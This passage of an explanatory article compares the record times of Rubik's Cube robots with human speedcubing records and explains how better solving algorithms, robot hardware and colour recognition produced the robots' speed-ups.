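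Robots overtook the fastest people on video in October 2011 and officially in November. The official margin was only 7 percent, and one more good solve by Zemdegs could have erased it. But no person beat 5.270 seconds until Burns in April 2015, and by then CUBESTORMER 3 had lowered the robot record to 3.253 seconds.

CubeStormer II overtook Zemdegs because it needed well under half as many moves. Its program searched for solutions of about 20 moves, so it averaged fewer than 4 turns per second over the whole solve, less than half his rate.

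### How the gap has grown

Dividing the human record by the robot record on the day of each robot run gives the following ratios:

| Date | Robot record | Human record | Human time ÷ robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2009 | 64 s | 7.08 s | 0.11 |
| Nov 2011 | 5.270 s | 5.66 s | 1.07 |
| Mar 2014 | 3.253 s | 5.55 s | 1.7 |
| Oct 2015 | 2.39 s | 5.25 s | 2.2 |
| Nov 2016 | 0.637 s | 4.74 s | 7.4 |
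| May 2024 | 0.305 s | 3.13 s | 10 |
| Apr 2025 | 0.103 s | 3.05 s | 30 |
| Nov 2026 | 0.081 s | 2.51 s | 31 |

In January 2009 the robot was nine times slower than the fastest person. The ratio of the human record time to the robot record time has mostly grown in jumps when a new robot appeared, and people have narrowed the gap between those jumps. Zajder's 2.76 seconds cut the ratio from 30 to 27 in February 2026, and Geng's 2.51 seconds cut it to 24 in October, seven weeks before Mitsubishi Electric's run raised it to 31. Over the 19 months between the last two robot records, the human record fell by 18 percent and the robot record by 21 percent.

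Sub1 Reloaded solved the cube in 0.637 seconds, which Digital Trends' *Robot enters record books for lightning quick Rubik's Cube solution* claimed was about the time a person needs for one turn. That was wrong for speedcubers, who could have made five or six turns in that time. The present robot record, however, is shorter than the 0.1 seconds a speedcuber needs for one turn at 10 turns per second.

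### Would fairer rules change the date?

Human solve times, unlike robot times, exclude inspection. Park looked at the cube for about 10 seconds before his 3.13-second solve, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California resident smashes Rubik's Cube world record with 3.13-second solve* (2023). Including inspection, he took roughly 13 seconds.

If inspection time had counted for people in 2011, robots would have taken the lead sooner. By May, the Australian students' robot, Ruby, had solved the cube in 10.69 seconds, including its scan. Zemdegs's record that month was 6.24 seconds, so Ruby would have been faster if he had inspected the cube for at least four and a half seconds. If the original CubeStormer's sub-10-second times also included scanning, robots were ahead in 2010. The official date would still be November 2011, because Guinness recognised no robot time between 64 and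 5.270 seconds.

Adding inspection time to people's solving times is too harsh on them, because they would inspect the cube for less time if it counted. The WCA dropped its event without inspection in 2006, so there are no recent official times for comparison. Not counting the time robots spend looking at the cube would also equalise the rules. Both corrections favour the robots, so neither can make the overtaking later than November 2011.

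If only turning speed is compared, robots overtook people later, around January 2016. To match Zemdegs's 9 turns per second, a robot making 20 moves would have to finish in about 2.2 seconds. Gromko's robot just missed that in October 2015, with a time of 2.39 seconds, and the sub-second machines easily beat it a few months later.

The 2011 date stays the same if we count only robots that grip the cube from outside, as a person does. CubeStormer II gripped the cube this way, though with four hands instead of two, and had no motors fixed to the cube's faces.

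Counting only robots that grip the cube would change the present comparison, however. CUBESTORMER 3 also gripped the cube, and Park's 3.13-second solve in June 2023 beat its time of 3.253 seconds. People have held the lead under this rule ever since, unless Gromko's machine also counts as a gripping robot. That lead is weak evidence of how fast a gripping robot could be today, because builders chasing the record had switched to direct drive and had no reason to keep improving robotic hands.

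Modified cubes are a smaller problem for the comparison. People use specially designed cubes too, and a core strong enough for Purdue's motors would do little for someone solving by hand. The drilled centres do help robots by letting motors grip the cube, but this is largely the same advantage as direct drive and shouldn't be counted twice.

Luck and repeated attempts affect both sides. A person's best solve can come from years of competition. If CubeStormer II's best filmed solve had counted in the same way, its lead in 2011 would have been 16 percent instead of 7. Comparing the current robot record with Wang's average raises today's ratio from 31 to 43, but that sets a robot's best solve against a person's typical one. A fair comparison would need an average of five from the robot.

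### How long did it take to pass through the human range?

In 2009, RuBot II solved the cube in 64 seconds, about as fast as a casual hobbyist. Less than three years later, CubeStormer II beat the fastest person in the world, which looks very quick compared with the progress of computers in most games.

The research group AI Impacts has studied how long machines took to get from beginner level to beyond the best people. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years, from a 1957 program rated around 800 to Rybka, which surpassed the highest human rating in 2006. For draughts, its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years. For Go, Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30.

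The writer Scott Alexander changed his mind because of these findings. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, he recalls that he once found it convincing that AI would go quickly from the level of the worst people to that of the best, until he saw how gradually chess programs had done it.

How long robots took to pass through the human range depends on the starting point. Battelle's Cubot took less than three minutes in 1983, when the best people needed about 30 seconds. The Christian Science Monitor describes Cubot as much faster than an average person. Counting from Cubot, robots took almost 29 years to pass through the human range, about as long as Go programs took. Hardly anyone seems to have been trying for most of that time, so the 29 years reflect a lack of interest more than the difficulty of the problem. Counting from RuBot II, robots took three years. That is a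 better guide to what a few determined builders could do, but it leaves out the slowest part of the human range.

Other tasks have the same problem with the starting point. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by AI Impacts' question, found that some programs had only faced experts, so it turned to comparing the particular advantages of computers and people.

The end point is uncertain too. For chess, AI Impacts chose a year in which the best program surpassed every human rating up to 2020, including those achieved later than the chosen year. By that standard, a cube robot must beat today's human record of 2.51 seconds, which one first did officially in October 2015. The transition then took almost seven years if counted from RuBot II, or nearly 33 if counted from Cubot.

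AI Impacts gives image recognition as an example of AI crossing the range of human performance quickly. Programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one between 2012 and 2015. But the human benchmarks were weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner level on five people and its expert level on the better of two trained annotators. Speedcubing has a far better measure of top human performance, since thousands of people practise for years to improve their times.

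The video game StarCraft raises a question closer to the one about robot hands. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, but warns that the result depends on whether the program may issue commands faster than a person can.

Machines kept improving after they passed the best people. The top chess program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020. Since November 2011, the robot cube record has fallen by a factor of 65 and the human record by a factor of 2.3.

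## How much of the speed-up came from better algorithms?

Better algorithms explain very little of the robots' progress since 2009. RuBot II, the first robot with an official time, already used a program that solved the cube in about 20 moves, and machines that beat it over the next decade needed about as many. Solutions had become much shorter before 2009, mostly between 1980 and 1992.

### Four stages and 52 moves

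Solving the cube a few pieces at a time typically takes 50 to 100 moves, according to *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997). The University of Illinois robot of 1982 averaged 110 moves.

The mathematician Morwen Thistlethwaite had already found a much shorter solution method. In August 1980, McKeeman told fellow enthusiasts about a booklet that included Thistlethwaite's 52-move algorithm (*Singmaster's talk at Stanford*, 1980). By July 1981, Thistlethwaite was sending instructions to people who asked for them. His letter and tables survive in *Thistlethwaite's 52-move algorithm*.

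Thistlethwaite's method works on all the pieces at once. Each stage brings the cube to a position that a smaller set of turns can solve, and from then on the solver uses only those turns.

| Stage | Turns still needed afterwards | Cases | Most moves, 1981 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No quarter turns of top or bottom | 2,048 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | No quarter turns of front or back either | 1,082,565 | 13 | 10 |
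| 3 | Half turns only | 29,400 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 | None (solved) | 663,552 | 17 | 15 |
| Total | | | 52 | 45 |

In Stage 1, for example, the solver fixes what Thistlethwaite called bad edges, the edge pieces that need an odd number of quarter turns of the top and bottom faces to return to their solved positions. Only those quarter turns can change whether an edge is good or bad. Once all twelve edges are good, the solver can stop using those turns, which keeps every edge good. Stage 1 takes at most seven moves, even when all twelve edges start out bad.

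The numbers of cases in the stages multiply to the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, but no stage has many more than a million, so a computer can store an answer for every case. The disadvantage is that the solution must pass through three intermediate goals, and the shortest route to each goal is rarely part of the shortest route to a solved cube.

### How the two-phase algorithm works

In 1992 Herbert Kociemba, a German cube enthusiast, published an algorithm with only one intermediate goal. Cubing History gives the title of his article as "Close to God's algorithm". The algorithm's first phase does the work of Thistlethwaite's first two stages, and its second phase does the rest.

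The intermediate goal is the set of positions that can be solved with any turns of the top and bottom faces but only half turns of the other four. *The Two-Phase Algorithm Coordinates*, on Kociemba's website, describes this set, which mathematicians call a subgroup. A position is in the subgroup if every corner and edge has the correct orientation and the four edges that belong in the middle layer are there, in any order.

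The program turns each condition into a number, or coordinate, which is zero when the condition holds. Corner orientation has 3⁷ = 2,187 values and edge orientation has 2¹¹ = 2,048. The four middle-layer edges can occupy 495 sets of places, ignoring their order. Phase one therefore has 2,187 × 2,048 × 495 = 2,217,093,120 cases. Phase two uses three other coordinates for the order of the corners, the eight top and bottom edges, and the four middle-layer edges, which give 40,320 × 40,320 × 24 ÷ 2 = 19,508,428,800 cases.

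The program uses pruning tables to rule out sequences of moves that can't reach the goal within the move limit. For each combination of coordinates, a table stores the fewest moves that bring them all to zero. If that number is nine and only eight moves remain, the program drops the sequence immediately. Many cases are reflections or rotations of others, so the tables need far fewer entries than there are cases. *Coordinates and Symmetry* groups the just over one million combinations of edge orientation and middle-layer places into 64,430 classes. Combining these classes with the 2,187 corner orientations gives about 141 million entries, enough to cover all 2.2 billion phase-one cases.

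The search starts with short phase-one sequences and then allows longer ones. Whenever a sequence reaches the subgroup, the program looks for a phase-two sequence that finishes the solve. It then keeps searching, because a longer first phase can lead to a much shorter second one. For example, the first solution might have 10 moves in phase one and 12 in phase two, for a total of 22, while a later one might have 11 and 5, for a total of 16.

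Once the program finds a solution, it searches only for shorter ones. Winter (1992) confirmed in an email discussion, *Kociemba's algorithm*, that his version of the program did this. It followed one sequence to its end before trying another, because he thought there were far too many sequences to store at once.

If the search continues until phase one alone solves the whole cube, the solution is the shortest possible. A robot's program stops long before that and uses the best solution it has found. The algorithm suits racing because the builder can choose how long it runs.

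An example in cube-solver's *Source code for cube_solver.solver.kociemba* shows how much longer a solution can be when the search stops early. The scramble has 9 moves. The two-phase solution has 7 moves in phase one and 11 in phase two, but the last move of phase one and the first of phase two turn the same face and merge into one, which leaves 17. When set to find the shortest solution, the same program finds one with 9 moves. Few random scrambles are that easy, so two-phase solutions are usually much closer to the shortest.

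### Why the shortest solution costs so much more

In 1997 Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, believed he was the first to find the shortest solutions to random positions. His program used iterative-deepening A*, which looks for a solution of one move, then two, then three, until it finds one. At each position, the program adds the moves made so far to a lower bound on the moves still needed. If the sum exceeds the length being tried, it abandons that sequence of moves. Because the lower bound is never too high, the program can't miss a solution of that length, so the first one it finds must be the shortest.

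The lower bound came from pattern databases, tables that give the exact number of moves needed to solve some of the pieces while ignoring the others. One table covered the eight corners, which have 88,179,840 arrangements and take up to 11 moves to solve. Two more covered six edges each. The program used the largest of the three values, which averaged 8.878 moves. Together, the tables took up 82 megabytes.

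Korf solved ten random positions. One needed 16 moves, three needed 17 and six needed 18. His program examined about 700,000 positions a second, taking roughly an hour and a half on the easiest and about 17 days on the hardest. He estimated that searching to 18 moves with a simpler lower bound and no pattern databases would take more than 250 years.

Most of this time goes into ruling out shorter solutions. Before the program can accept an 18-move solution as the shortest, it has to show that no 17-move solution exists, which took about two days. Each extra move multiplies the work by about 13. There are 18 possible first moves but fewer choices after that, because the program can skip a second turn of the same face and needs to try turns of opposite faces in only one order.

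Accepting a slightly longer solution makes the search much easier because there are many more long solutions than short ones. Korf counted about 2.5 × 10²⁰ sequences of 18 moves, or roughly six for every position of the cube. Each additional move multiplies that number by 13.35, which gives about 1,000 sequences per position at 20 moves and 180,000 at 22. A program that accepts a 22-move solution also doesn't have to prove that no shorter one exists.

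More memory makes the optimal search faster. Korf proposed that the number of positions searched is roughly the total number of positions divided by the number of entries in the tables. Grumser (2022) tested this with nearly a terabyte of tables and found that it still held for tables about a thousand times larger than Korf's.

Even that is far too slow for a record attempt. Korf's ten searches averaged about 350 billion positions each, so tables a thousand times larger would still leave about 350 million to search. A computer would have to check 35 billion positions a second to finish in 10 milliseconds, and the solution it found would typically save a robot two or three moves.

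### Proving that 20 moves are enough

Thistlethwaite's 52 was an upper limit on God's number, the most moves any position needs. It took thirty years to bring the limit down to the true value. These are the main steps, mostly as dated by Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010), in *God's Number is 20*:

| Date | Moves that always suffice | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| by Aug 1980 | 52 | Morwen Thistlethwaite |
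| about 1990 | 42 | Hans Kloosterman |
| Jan 1995 | 29 | Michael Reid |
| Dec 2005 | 28 | Silviu Radu |
| Apr 2006 | 27 | Silviu Radu |
| May 2007 | 26 | Dan Kunkle and Gene Cooperman |
| Mar 2008 | 25 | Tomas Rokicki |
| Aug 2008 | 22 | Tomas Rokicki and John Welborn |
| Jul 2010 | 20 | Rokicki, Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge |

Reid's limit came from the two-phase algorithm. He showed that phase one never needs more than 12 moves and phase two never more than 18, for a total of 30. He could always avoid the worst case in one of the phases, which lowered the limit to 29. The same month, he proved that a position called the superflip needs 20 moves. In the superflip, every piece is in its place and every corner is correct, but all twelve edges are flipped. Together, the two results showed that God's number was between 20 and 29.

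Rokicki and his colleagues closed the gap by dividing all the positions into 2,217,093,120 sets, one for each phase-one case. Each set contains 19,508,428,800 positions, the number of phase-two cases. They used symmetry and overlaps between sets to reduce the number they had to solve to 55,882,296, and their program needed about 20 seconds for each. That comes to about 35 years of computing on one processor, which they spread over many machines. The program could solve each set so quickly because it accepted any solution of 20 moves or fewer, without checking whether it was the shortest.

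Kociemba writes in *Two-Phase-Algorithm and God's Algorithm* that Rokicki had analysed only 1.28 million sets for the earlier limit of 22 moves. That took 50 years of single-core computing time. Positions in neighbouring sets are only a move or two apart, so solving one set within 20 moves also limits how many moves the sets around it can need.

*God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* (Rokicki and Davidson, 2014) proved the corresponding limit of 26 quarter turns. In 1998, Reid had found a position that needs all 26.

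None of these proofs made robots faster. They limit how many moves the hardest position can require, but a robot needs a short solution to its current position, and the two-phase algorithm could already find one.

### The fewest moves or the least time

The shortest solution isn't always the fastest for a robot, because half turns, simultaneous turns of opposite faces and corner cutting all affect how long a given number of moves takes. A solution that switches faces more often also has more chances for corner cutting.

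The superflip shows all three effects. In the notation cubers use, U, D, L, R, F and B are clockwise quarter turns of the upper, lower, left, right, front and back faces. An apostrophe makes a turn anticlockwise and a 2 makes it a half turn. One of the shortest solutions has 20 moves:

U R2 F B R B2 R U2 L B2 R U' D' R2 F R' L B2 U2 F2

A longer solution has 22:

R' U2 B L' F U' B D F U D' L D2 F' R B' D F' U' B' U D'

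Suppose a robot needs 10 milliseconds for a quarter turn and 15 for a half turn, and corner cutting saves 2 milliseconds whenever the next turn is on an adjacent face.

| | 20-move solution | 22-move solution |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | 12 | 20 |
| Half turns | 8 | 2 |
| Time with one turn after another | 240 ms | 230 ms |
| Opposite pairs turned together | 3 | 2 |
| Time with pairs | 210 ms | 210 ms |
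| Changes to an adjacent face | 16 | 19 |
| Time with pairs and corner cutting | 178 ms | 172 ms |

If the robot makes one turn at a time, the 22-move solution is faster because it has only two half turns. If the robot can turn opposite faces at the same time, the 20-move solution gains more and the two times become equal. Corner cutting then puts the 22-move solution 6 milliseconds ahead. If a half turn took the motor twice as long as a quarter turn, that lead would grow to 36 milliseconds.

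So a solver for a robot should add up estimated times instead of counting moves. The two-phase search suits this well because it produces many solutions to compare. But the gains are small when the solutions have similar lengths, and a much shorter solution will nearly always be faster. On the same robot without corner cutting, cube-solver's 17-move solution would take 195 milliseconds and its 9-move solution 95. Looking for the 9-move solution would reduce the total time if the search took less than 100 milliseconds longer.

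Builders used some of these savings before there was an official record. OrionRobots' *Rubot II* (2006) describes a University of Michigan robot that turned opposite faces at the same time. The best solution also depends on how the robot holds the cube. *Lego robot solves Rubik's Cube in 5 seconds?* (Wong, 2012) suggests that the half turns in phase two helped CubeStormer II because its four grippers could make them without letting go. Wong had not built the robot, so this is an informed guess.

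### Solvers that learn

Korf also wrote the first paper on the cube in the artificial intelligence literature, in 1985. It described a program that learned to solve the cube and took 86 moves on average.

The best-known modern learned solver is DeepCubeA. In *Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search*, Agostinelli and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on positions made by scrambling solved cubes, so that it could estimate how many moves a position is from solved. A search related to A* then used these estimates in place of pattern databases. Unlike Korf's lower bounds, the estimates can be too high, so the search can miss the shortest solution.

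DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 of its test positions and found a shortest solution to about 60 percent of them. Its solutions averaged 21.5 quarter turns. Finding a solution took about 24 seconds on average, roughly 300 times as long as the entire record solve of 0.081 seconds.

Learned solvers have since become better and faster. *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (2025) combined a neural network with beam search, which keeps only the most promising positions after each move. Chervov and colleagues reported that their solver found shortest solutions for more than 98 percent of their 3×3×3 test positions and worked more than 26 times as fast as the most efficient earlier learned solver. The solver also found shorter solutions than other programs for 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes, where complete tables are much harder to build.

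There is no sign that any record robot used a learned solver, and a builder would have little reason to choose one for the 3×3×3 cube. The two-phase algorithm already finds solutions within a few moves of the shortest, in a few hundredths of a second or less.

### How much was left for algorithms to improve

In 2006, more than two years before its official record, RuBot II was already using Kociemba's own program, Cube Explorer, which usually needed at most about 20 moves, according to Make's *RuBot II* (2006). The robot took up to about 50 seconds after scanning the cube then, and about 35 by 2009. The solutions could hardly get any shorter, so the improvement almost certainly came from faster turning.

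Later machines used similar methods. Wong identified CubeStormer II's solver as a two-phase program. Verma (2018), in *Robot solves Rubik's Cube in 0.38 secs, breaks world record*, reports that the MIT machine used min2phase, a fast version of the two-phase algorithm, and solved the cube in 21 moves. Verma's report is a short news digest, but the move count fits the machine's timing. Sub1 Reloaded also took 21 moves.

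Shorter solutions contributed almost nothing to the speed-up, because RuBot II already needed about 20 moves. Even if it had used Thistlethwaite's method and needed about 50, going from 50 moves to 20 would have cut the turning time by a factor of 2.5, or 1.3 halvings. The official record fell by a factor of 790, or 9.6 halvings.

Algorithms play a larger role in the speed-up if the comparison starts with the University of Illinois robot. Its solutions averaged 110 moves, about 5.5 times as many as modern ones. But its solves took 12 minutes, nearly 9,000 times as long as the current record, so other improvements account for a factor of about 1,600.

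From RuBot II to the MIT machine, the number of moves barely changed, but each move became about 110 times as fast. RuBot II made about 20 moves in 35 seconds, or one every 1.75 seconds. *The Rubik's Contraption* (2018) gives the MIT machine's turning time as about 335 milliseconds, which at 21 moves is one every 16 milliseconds.

A better algorithm can also save computing time by finding the same solution sooner. If about 35 of the 64 seconds in RuBot II's record went into turning, scanning and computing took the other 29. If scanning and computing had taken no time and the solver had always found an 18-move solution, RuBot II would still have needed about 32 seconds, which is half its record time but nearly 400 times the current record.

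On the MIT machine, image capture and computing together took about 45 milliseconds. Some of the reduction in that time came from better cameras and faster processors, so it wasn't all due to better programs.

Fast computing became essential once robots could turn the cube quickly. The University of Illinois computer took 0.2 seconds, which made no practical difference to a 12-minute solve. Today the same delay would be about two and a half times as long as the entire record solve.

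## How did the hardware get from seconds to milliseconds?

Between RuBot II and the MIT machine, each move became about 110 times as fast. The biggest change was in how robots held the cube. CubeStormer II and CUBESTORMER 3 gripped it with mechanical hands, which had to keep letting go and gripping again. From 2016 the record machines had a motor attached to each face. After that, builders saved time mostly by shortening the waits between turns and reading the colours faster. Better motors seem to have mattered less, at least until 2026.

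### From hands to shafts

In CUBESTORMER 3, a Samsung Galaxy S4 phone analysed the cube and sent instructions to four robotic hands, while eight Lego Mindstorms control bricks ran the motors, according to Arm (2014). Gilday recalled on Arm's website that he had struggled to make his own design fast and strong enough before he teamed up with Dobson.

After a robot hand turns a face by a quarter turn, its fingers are at right angles to where they started and can block the hands next to it. The hand then has to let go, rotate back and grip again, so one move of the solution can take four movements of the machine.

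Four hands also leave two of the cube's six faces unheld. To turn one of those, two opposite hands let go, the other two rotate the whole cube by 90 degrees, and all four take hold again before the turn can begin. A good program can save some of this time by resetting one hand while another is turning. Even so, if CUBESTORMER 3 made 20 moves, it averaged about 160 milliseconds per move.

A shaft in the centre of each face makes these extra movements unnecessary. The centres never change places, so the motor on the red centre can turn the red face throughout the solve. A shaft also works equally well in any position, so the motor can start each turn where the last one ended. Because the cube stays still, two fixed cameras at opposite corners can cover all six faces, whereas a gripping machine with one camera has to rotate the cube to photograph every face.

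The disadvantage is that somebody has to attach the cube to the machine. Flatland and Rose drilled holes in their cube to do this. The rest of their robot consisted of motors, webcams and 3D-printed parts, according to WGBH (2016). Yet its best filmed time was 1.04 seconds, or about 50 milliseconds per move, three times as fast as CUBESTORMER 3.

The same change of design came later to the megaminx, a similar puzzle with 12 faces. In July 2026, a robot from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology with 12 motors, one for each face, solved a megaminx in 9.6 seconds, 68 times as fast as the previous robot record, according to Ferra.ru's *Робот МФТИ установил мировой рекорд по сборке головоломки мегаминкс* (2026). Ferra.ru also reported that the project's leader, Ilya Osokin, said earlier robots were slow because they constantly had to reorient the puzzle. The previous record must have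 been about 11 minutes, so the earlier robots were probably not very refined, and the factor of 68 overstates how much faster a robot with a motor on every face would be than a good gripping robot.

### How long one turn takes

The quickest way to turn a face and stop it again is to accelerate as hard as possible for half the turn and brake equally hard for the other half. Let θ be the angle in radians, α the angular acceleration and t the turn time. During the first half, which lasts t/2, the face covers half the angle:

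θ/2 = ½ × α × (t/2)²

Solving for t gives:

**t = 2√(θ/α), where α = torque ÷ moment of inertia**

Torque is the twisting force of the motor, and the moment of inertia measures how hard an object is to spin up. A quarter turn is π/2, or about 1.57 radians. These are the requirements for the 9 milliseconds Mitsubishi Electric gave for TOKUFASTbot and for the 4 milliseconds reported for its successor:

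| | Quarter turn in 9 ms | Quarter turn in 4 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 78,000 rad/s² | 393,000 rad/s² |
| Top speed, halfway through | 3,300 rpm | 7,500 rpm |
| Torque to move the face alone | 1.2 N·m | 5.9 N·m |
| Peak power to move the face alone | 0.4 kW | 4.6 kW |

The torque and power figures assume that a face has a moment of inertia of 150 g·cm². That number is a guess from a reader's comment under Katz's build log, *The Rubik's Contraption*, but it is about right for a 30-gram square slab 5.5 centimetres wide. A real motor needs more torque than this because it also has to spin its own rotor.

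Halving the turn time takes four times the torque, because the time varies inversely with the square root of the acceleration. The top speed also doubles, and power is torque multiplied by speed, so the peak power rises eightfold. Going from 9 milliseconds to 4 takes about 5 times the torque and 11 times the peak power. A turn in 0.9 milliseconds, the time New Atlas mistakenly gave for TOKUFASTbot, would take 100 times the torque and 1,000 times the peak power of a 9-millisecond turn, or about 400 kilowatts for one face.

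Faster motors alone can't explain the progress since RuBot II. By the same formula, a motor would need to accelerate a face about 12,000 times as hard to turn it 110 times as fast, so most of RuBot II's 1.75 seconds per move must have gone into something other than turning a face. Rotating the whole cube doesn't bring it any closer to being solved, and it is slow even with good motors because a cube has three times the moment of inertia of one of its layers. If two hands share the work, each as strong as the motor that turns a face, the rotation takes √(3/2), or 1.22, times as long as a quarter turn of a face.

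A larger motor isn't always faster, because its rotor is heavier. Katz first tested a big ServoDisc, a disc-shaped motor he had found among spare parts, which made a quarter turn in just under 15 milliseconds. For the finished machine he used six smaller ServoDiscs, which had more torque for their rotor inertia. A reader suggested a longer, thinner motor, which accelerates faster without a load. Katz replied that such a motor also has less torque, and it has to move the cube as well as itself. The reader estimated that his motor would at best double the acceleration, which by the formula would shorten each turn by 29 percent.

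### Sub1 Reloaded and the MIT machine

Albert Beer's Sub1 Reloaded took 637 milliseconds to make its 21 moves in November 2016. It used Rokicki's version of the two-phase algorithm, according to UPI (2017), and a board with an Infineon microcontroller operated the motors. The chip came from a family that carmakers use in driver assistance systems. The robot had six motors with flexible connections to their shafts, according to Power Electronic Tips.

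Neither Beer nor Infineon seems to have published a breakdown of the 637 milliseconds. If the turns had taken all of it, they would have averaged 30 milliseconds each. If opening the shutters, taking the pictures and computing the solution took 100 milliseconds, the turns would have averaged about 26.

UPI links the 250-millisecond improvement over the first Sub1, about 12 milliseconds per move, to the new Infineon chip. The chip can be only part of the explanation, because a quicker controller can shorten the delay before each turn and time the motor's braking better, but it can't give the motor more torque. Infineon was also showing the robot at a trade fair to advertise its chips.

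Katz and Di Carlo found an easier improvement. They watched videos of the earlier robots and noticed that the motors were not the fastest available, as Di Carlo told O'Leary. Their own machine took 380 milliseconds. Katz's log gives the time for images and computing, the motion time and the approximate length of a quarter turn. If six of the 21 moves were half turns, the budget was roughly this:

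| Part of the solve | Time |
|---|---|
| Taking images and computing | 45 ms |
| 15 quarter turns at 10 ms | 150 ms |
| 6 half turns at 14 ms | 85 ms |
| Waits between turns | 100 ms |
| **Total** | **380 ms** |

Waiting between turns therefore took more than a quarter of the solve, over twice as long as the cameras and the computer combined.

The waits came from Di Carlo's method of keeping the faces from colliding. The computer sent the whole solution to all six motor controllers in advance. Each controller switched off a signal when its motor started to move and switched it on again when the turn was complete. A circuit called an AND gate combined the six signals, and its output came on only when every motor had stopped. Each controller counted these outputs to track its place in the solution and started its motor when its turn came. Only opposite faces could turn at the same time, so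 corner cutting was impossible. The gate also reacted late. In the high-speed video of the fastest solve, it signalled the end a few milliseconds after the cube was effectively solved.

Katz thought the machine could solve the cube about 100 milliseconds faster, which is roughly the total length of the waits. But he and Di Carlo had lost interest in tuning it. They needed a high-speed camera to find each fault, and mistakes often broke the cube or burned out transistors. At 60 volts, one controller failed twice when the cube locked up.

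In one test at 40 volts, the machine used 240 joules for a solve and drew about 1,300 watts at its peak. If the reader's guess for the moment of inertia is right, getting a face up to speed for a 10-millisecond quarter turn takes only 0.7 joules, or about 16 joules for 21 turns. Nearly all the energy must then have gone into spinning the rotors, overcoming friction and heating the motors.

### How TOKUFASTbot avoided the waits

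TOKUFASTbot made a quarter turn in 9 milliseconds, only 1 millisecond faster than the MIT machine. The team's most important problem was shortening the time a face takes to settle at exactly 90 degrees after a turn. A motor that stops abruptly tends to overshoot and vibrate, and turning the next face before the first has settled can break the cube. Nakaue explains that running the motor faster can therefore make the whole move slower.

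They connected the motors to the claws with rigid couplings, whereas Sub1 Reloaded had flexible ones, and removed as much play as they could from the cube. They also limited jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because sudden changes cause vibration. To limit it, they stored in the controller a smooth motion curve for each kind of turn. During the solve, the industrial computer only had to send the numbers of the curves to use.

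The formula assumes that the motor switches instantly from full acceleration to full braking, and Katz programmed his controllers to follow this minimum-time pattern. If the acceleration instead rises and falls like a sine wave, a turn with the same peak torque takes 25 percent longer. That adds a little over 2 milliseconds to a 9-millisecond turn, so a smooth curve is worthwhile only if it reduces settling time by more than that.

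The controller also started each motor at a fixed time instead of waiting for a signal that the previous turn had finished. It loaded each motor's next curve before the current one ended. The motors followed their curves closely enough that the faces didn't collide. The MIT machine's AND gate was safer, since it would hold back the next turn if a motor was late.

Tuning made the robot much faster even with the same parts. With the automatic tuning in Mitsubishi's servo amplifiers, which drive the motors, the moves took about half a second. The team then adjusted the controls by hand and ran the motors at their maximum torque, three times the rated value. The finished robot needed 305 milliseconds for the complete solve, so the motion time must have fallen by roughly 40 percent or more.

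Neither Nakaue's article nor Mitsubishi Electric's announcement gives the number of moves in the record solve. Twenty moves would have taken about 180 milliseconds if all were quarter turns and about 200 if six were half turns. That leaves 105 to 125 milliseconds for images, computing, communication and any remaining waits. If this estimate is right, TOKUFASTbot turned the cube faster than the MIT machine but took longer to start.

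### Reading the colours

Orange is the main difficulty in recognising a cube's six colours with stationary cameras. On the MIT machine, red and orange looked too similar on the cheap PlayStation Eye cameras, so Katz and Di Carlo coloured the orange squares black with a marker pen, which Katz said was apparently allowed. Their program then averaged the pixels within a hand-drawn outline around each square and compared the result with fixed thresholds.

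Mitsubishi Electric's engineers kept the orange and trained a classifier to tell the colours apart. Red and orange are hard to separate because each covers a range of red, green and blue values, from bright to shaded, and the two ranges lie side by side. The engineers first used kernel principal component analysis, a slow method that separated the colours in about 5,000 images and opened a gap between red and orange. They used the results to train a small two-layer neural network, then refined the network on about 5,000 images. The network was fast enough for the solve because it worked directly on the camera's colour values. According to Mitsubishi Electric's *「パズルキューブを最速で解くロボット」ギネス世界記録TM認定* (2024), the system also corrected for the shadows of the robot's own claws.

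Nakaue gives the small network's error rate as about 0.1 percent. If that applied independently to each of the 48 squares around the centres, about one solve in 21 would start with at least one wrong colour. A program could detect the errors that produce an impossible cube, but correcting them would take time.

The students at Purdue accepted errors more openly. Their program used raw data from the camera sensors, without first converting it into a picture, and checked only small spots on each square. Matthew Patrohay, one of the four, told an interviewer that being right 90 percent of the time was good enough, according to Tech Edition (2025). He must have meant 90 percent of solves, because a program that read each square correctly only 90 percent of the time would get all 48 right less than once in a hundred attempts. Failing one solve in ten is acceptable when chasing a record because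 the team can try again.

The cameras had to become faster, as well as the programs. An ordinary webcam that takes 30 pictures a second produces one every 33 milliseconds, which is 5 percent of Sub1 Reloaded's solve but would be a third of the Purdue robot's. Di Carlo got the PlayStation cameras to run at about 150 pictures a second, or one every 7 milliseconds. Purdue's industrial cameras had exposures as short as ten microseconds, according to ZME Science. Short exposures let in little light, so they call for strong lamps like the LEDs Katz mounted beside his cameras. The image data also has to reach the computer, so the Purdue team used low-resolution cameras, which have less to send.

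Mitsubishi Electric's engineers had deliberately traded some accuracy for speed in their colour recognition, so ZME Science is unfair to them when it presents vision as a bottleneck that earlier record holders neglected. Vision also can't account for the whole improvement. Purdubik's Cube, the students' robot, was 202 milliseconds faster than TOKUFASTbot, which probably spent at most 125 milliseconds on everything except turning. Even if the students had eliminated those 125 milliseconds, they would still have needed to save another 77 on the turns.

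### Corner cutting and a very tight cube

Purdubik's Cube saved much of that time by overlapping its turns. The students used an existing solver, Elias Frantar's Rob-Twophase, which is designed for robots and can plan simultaneous turns of opposite faces. They also used corner cutting, starting one face before the adjacent one had finished turning.

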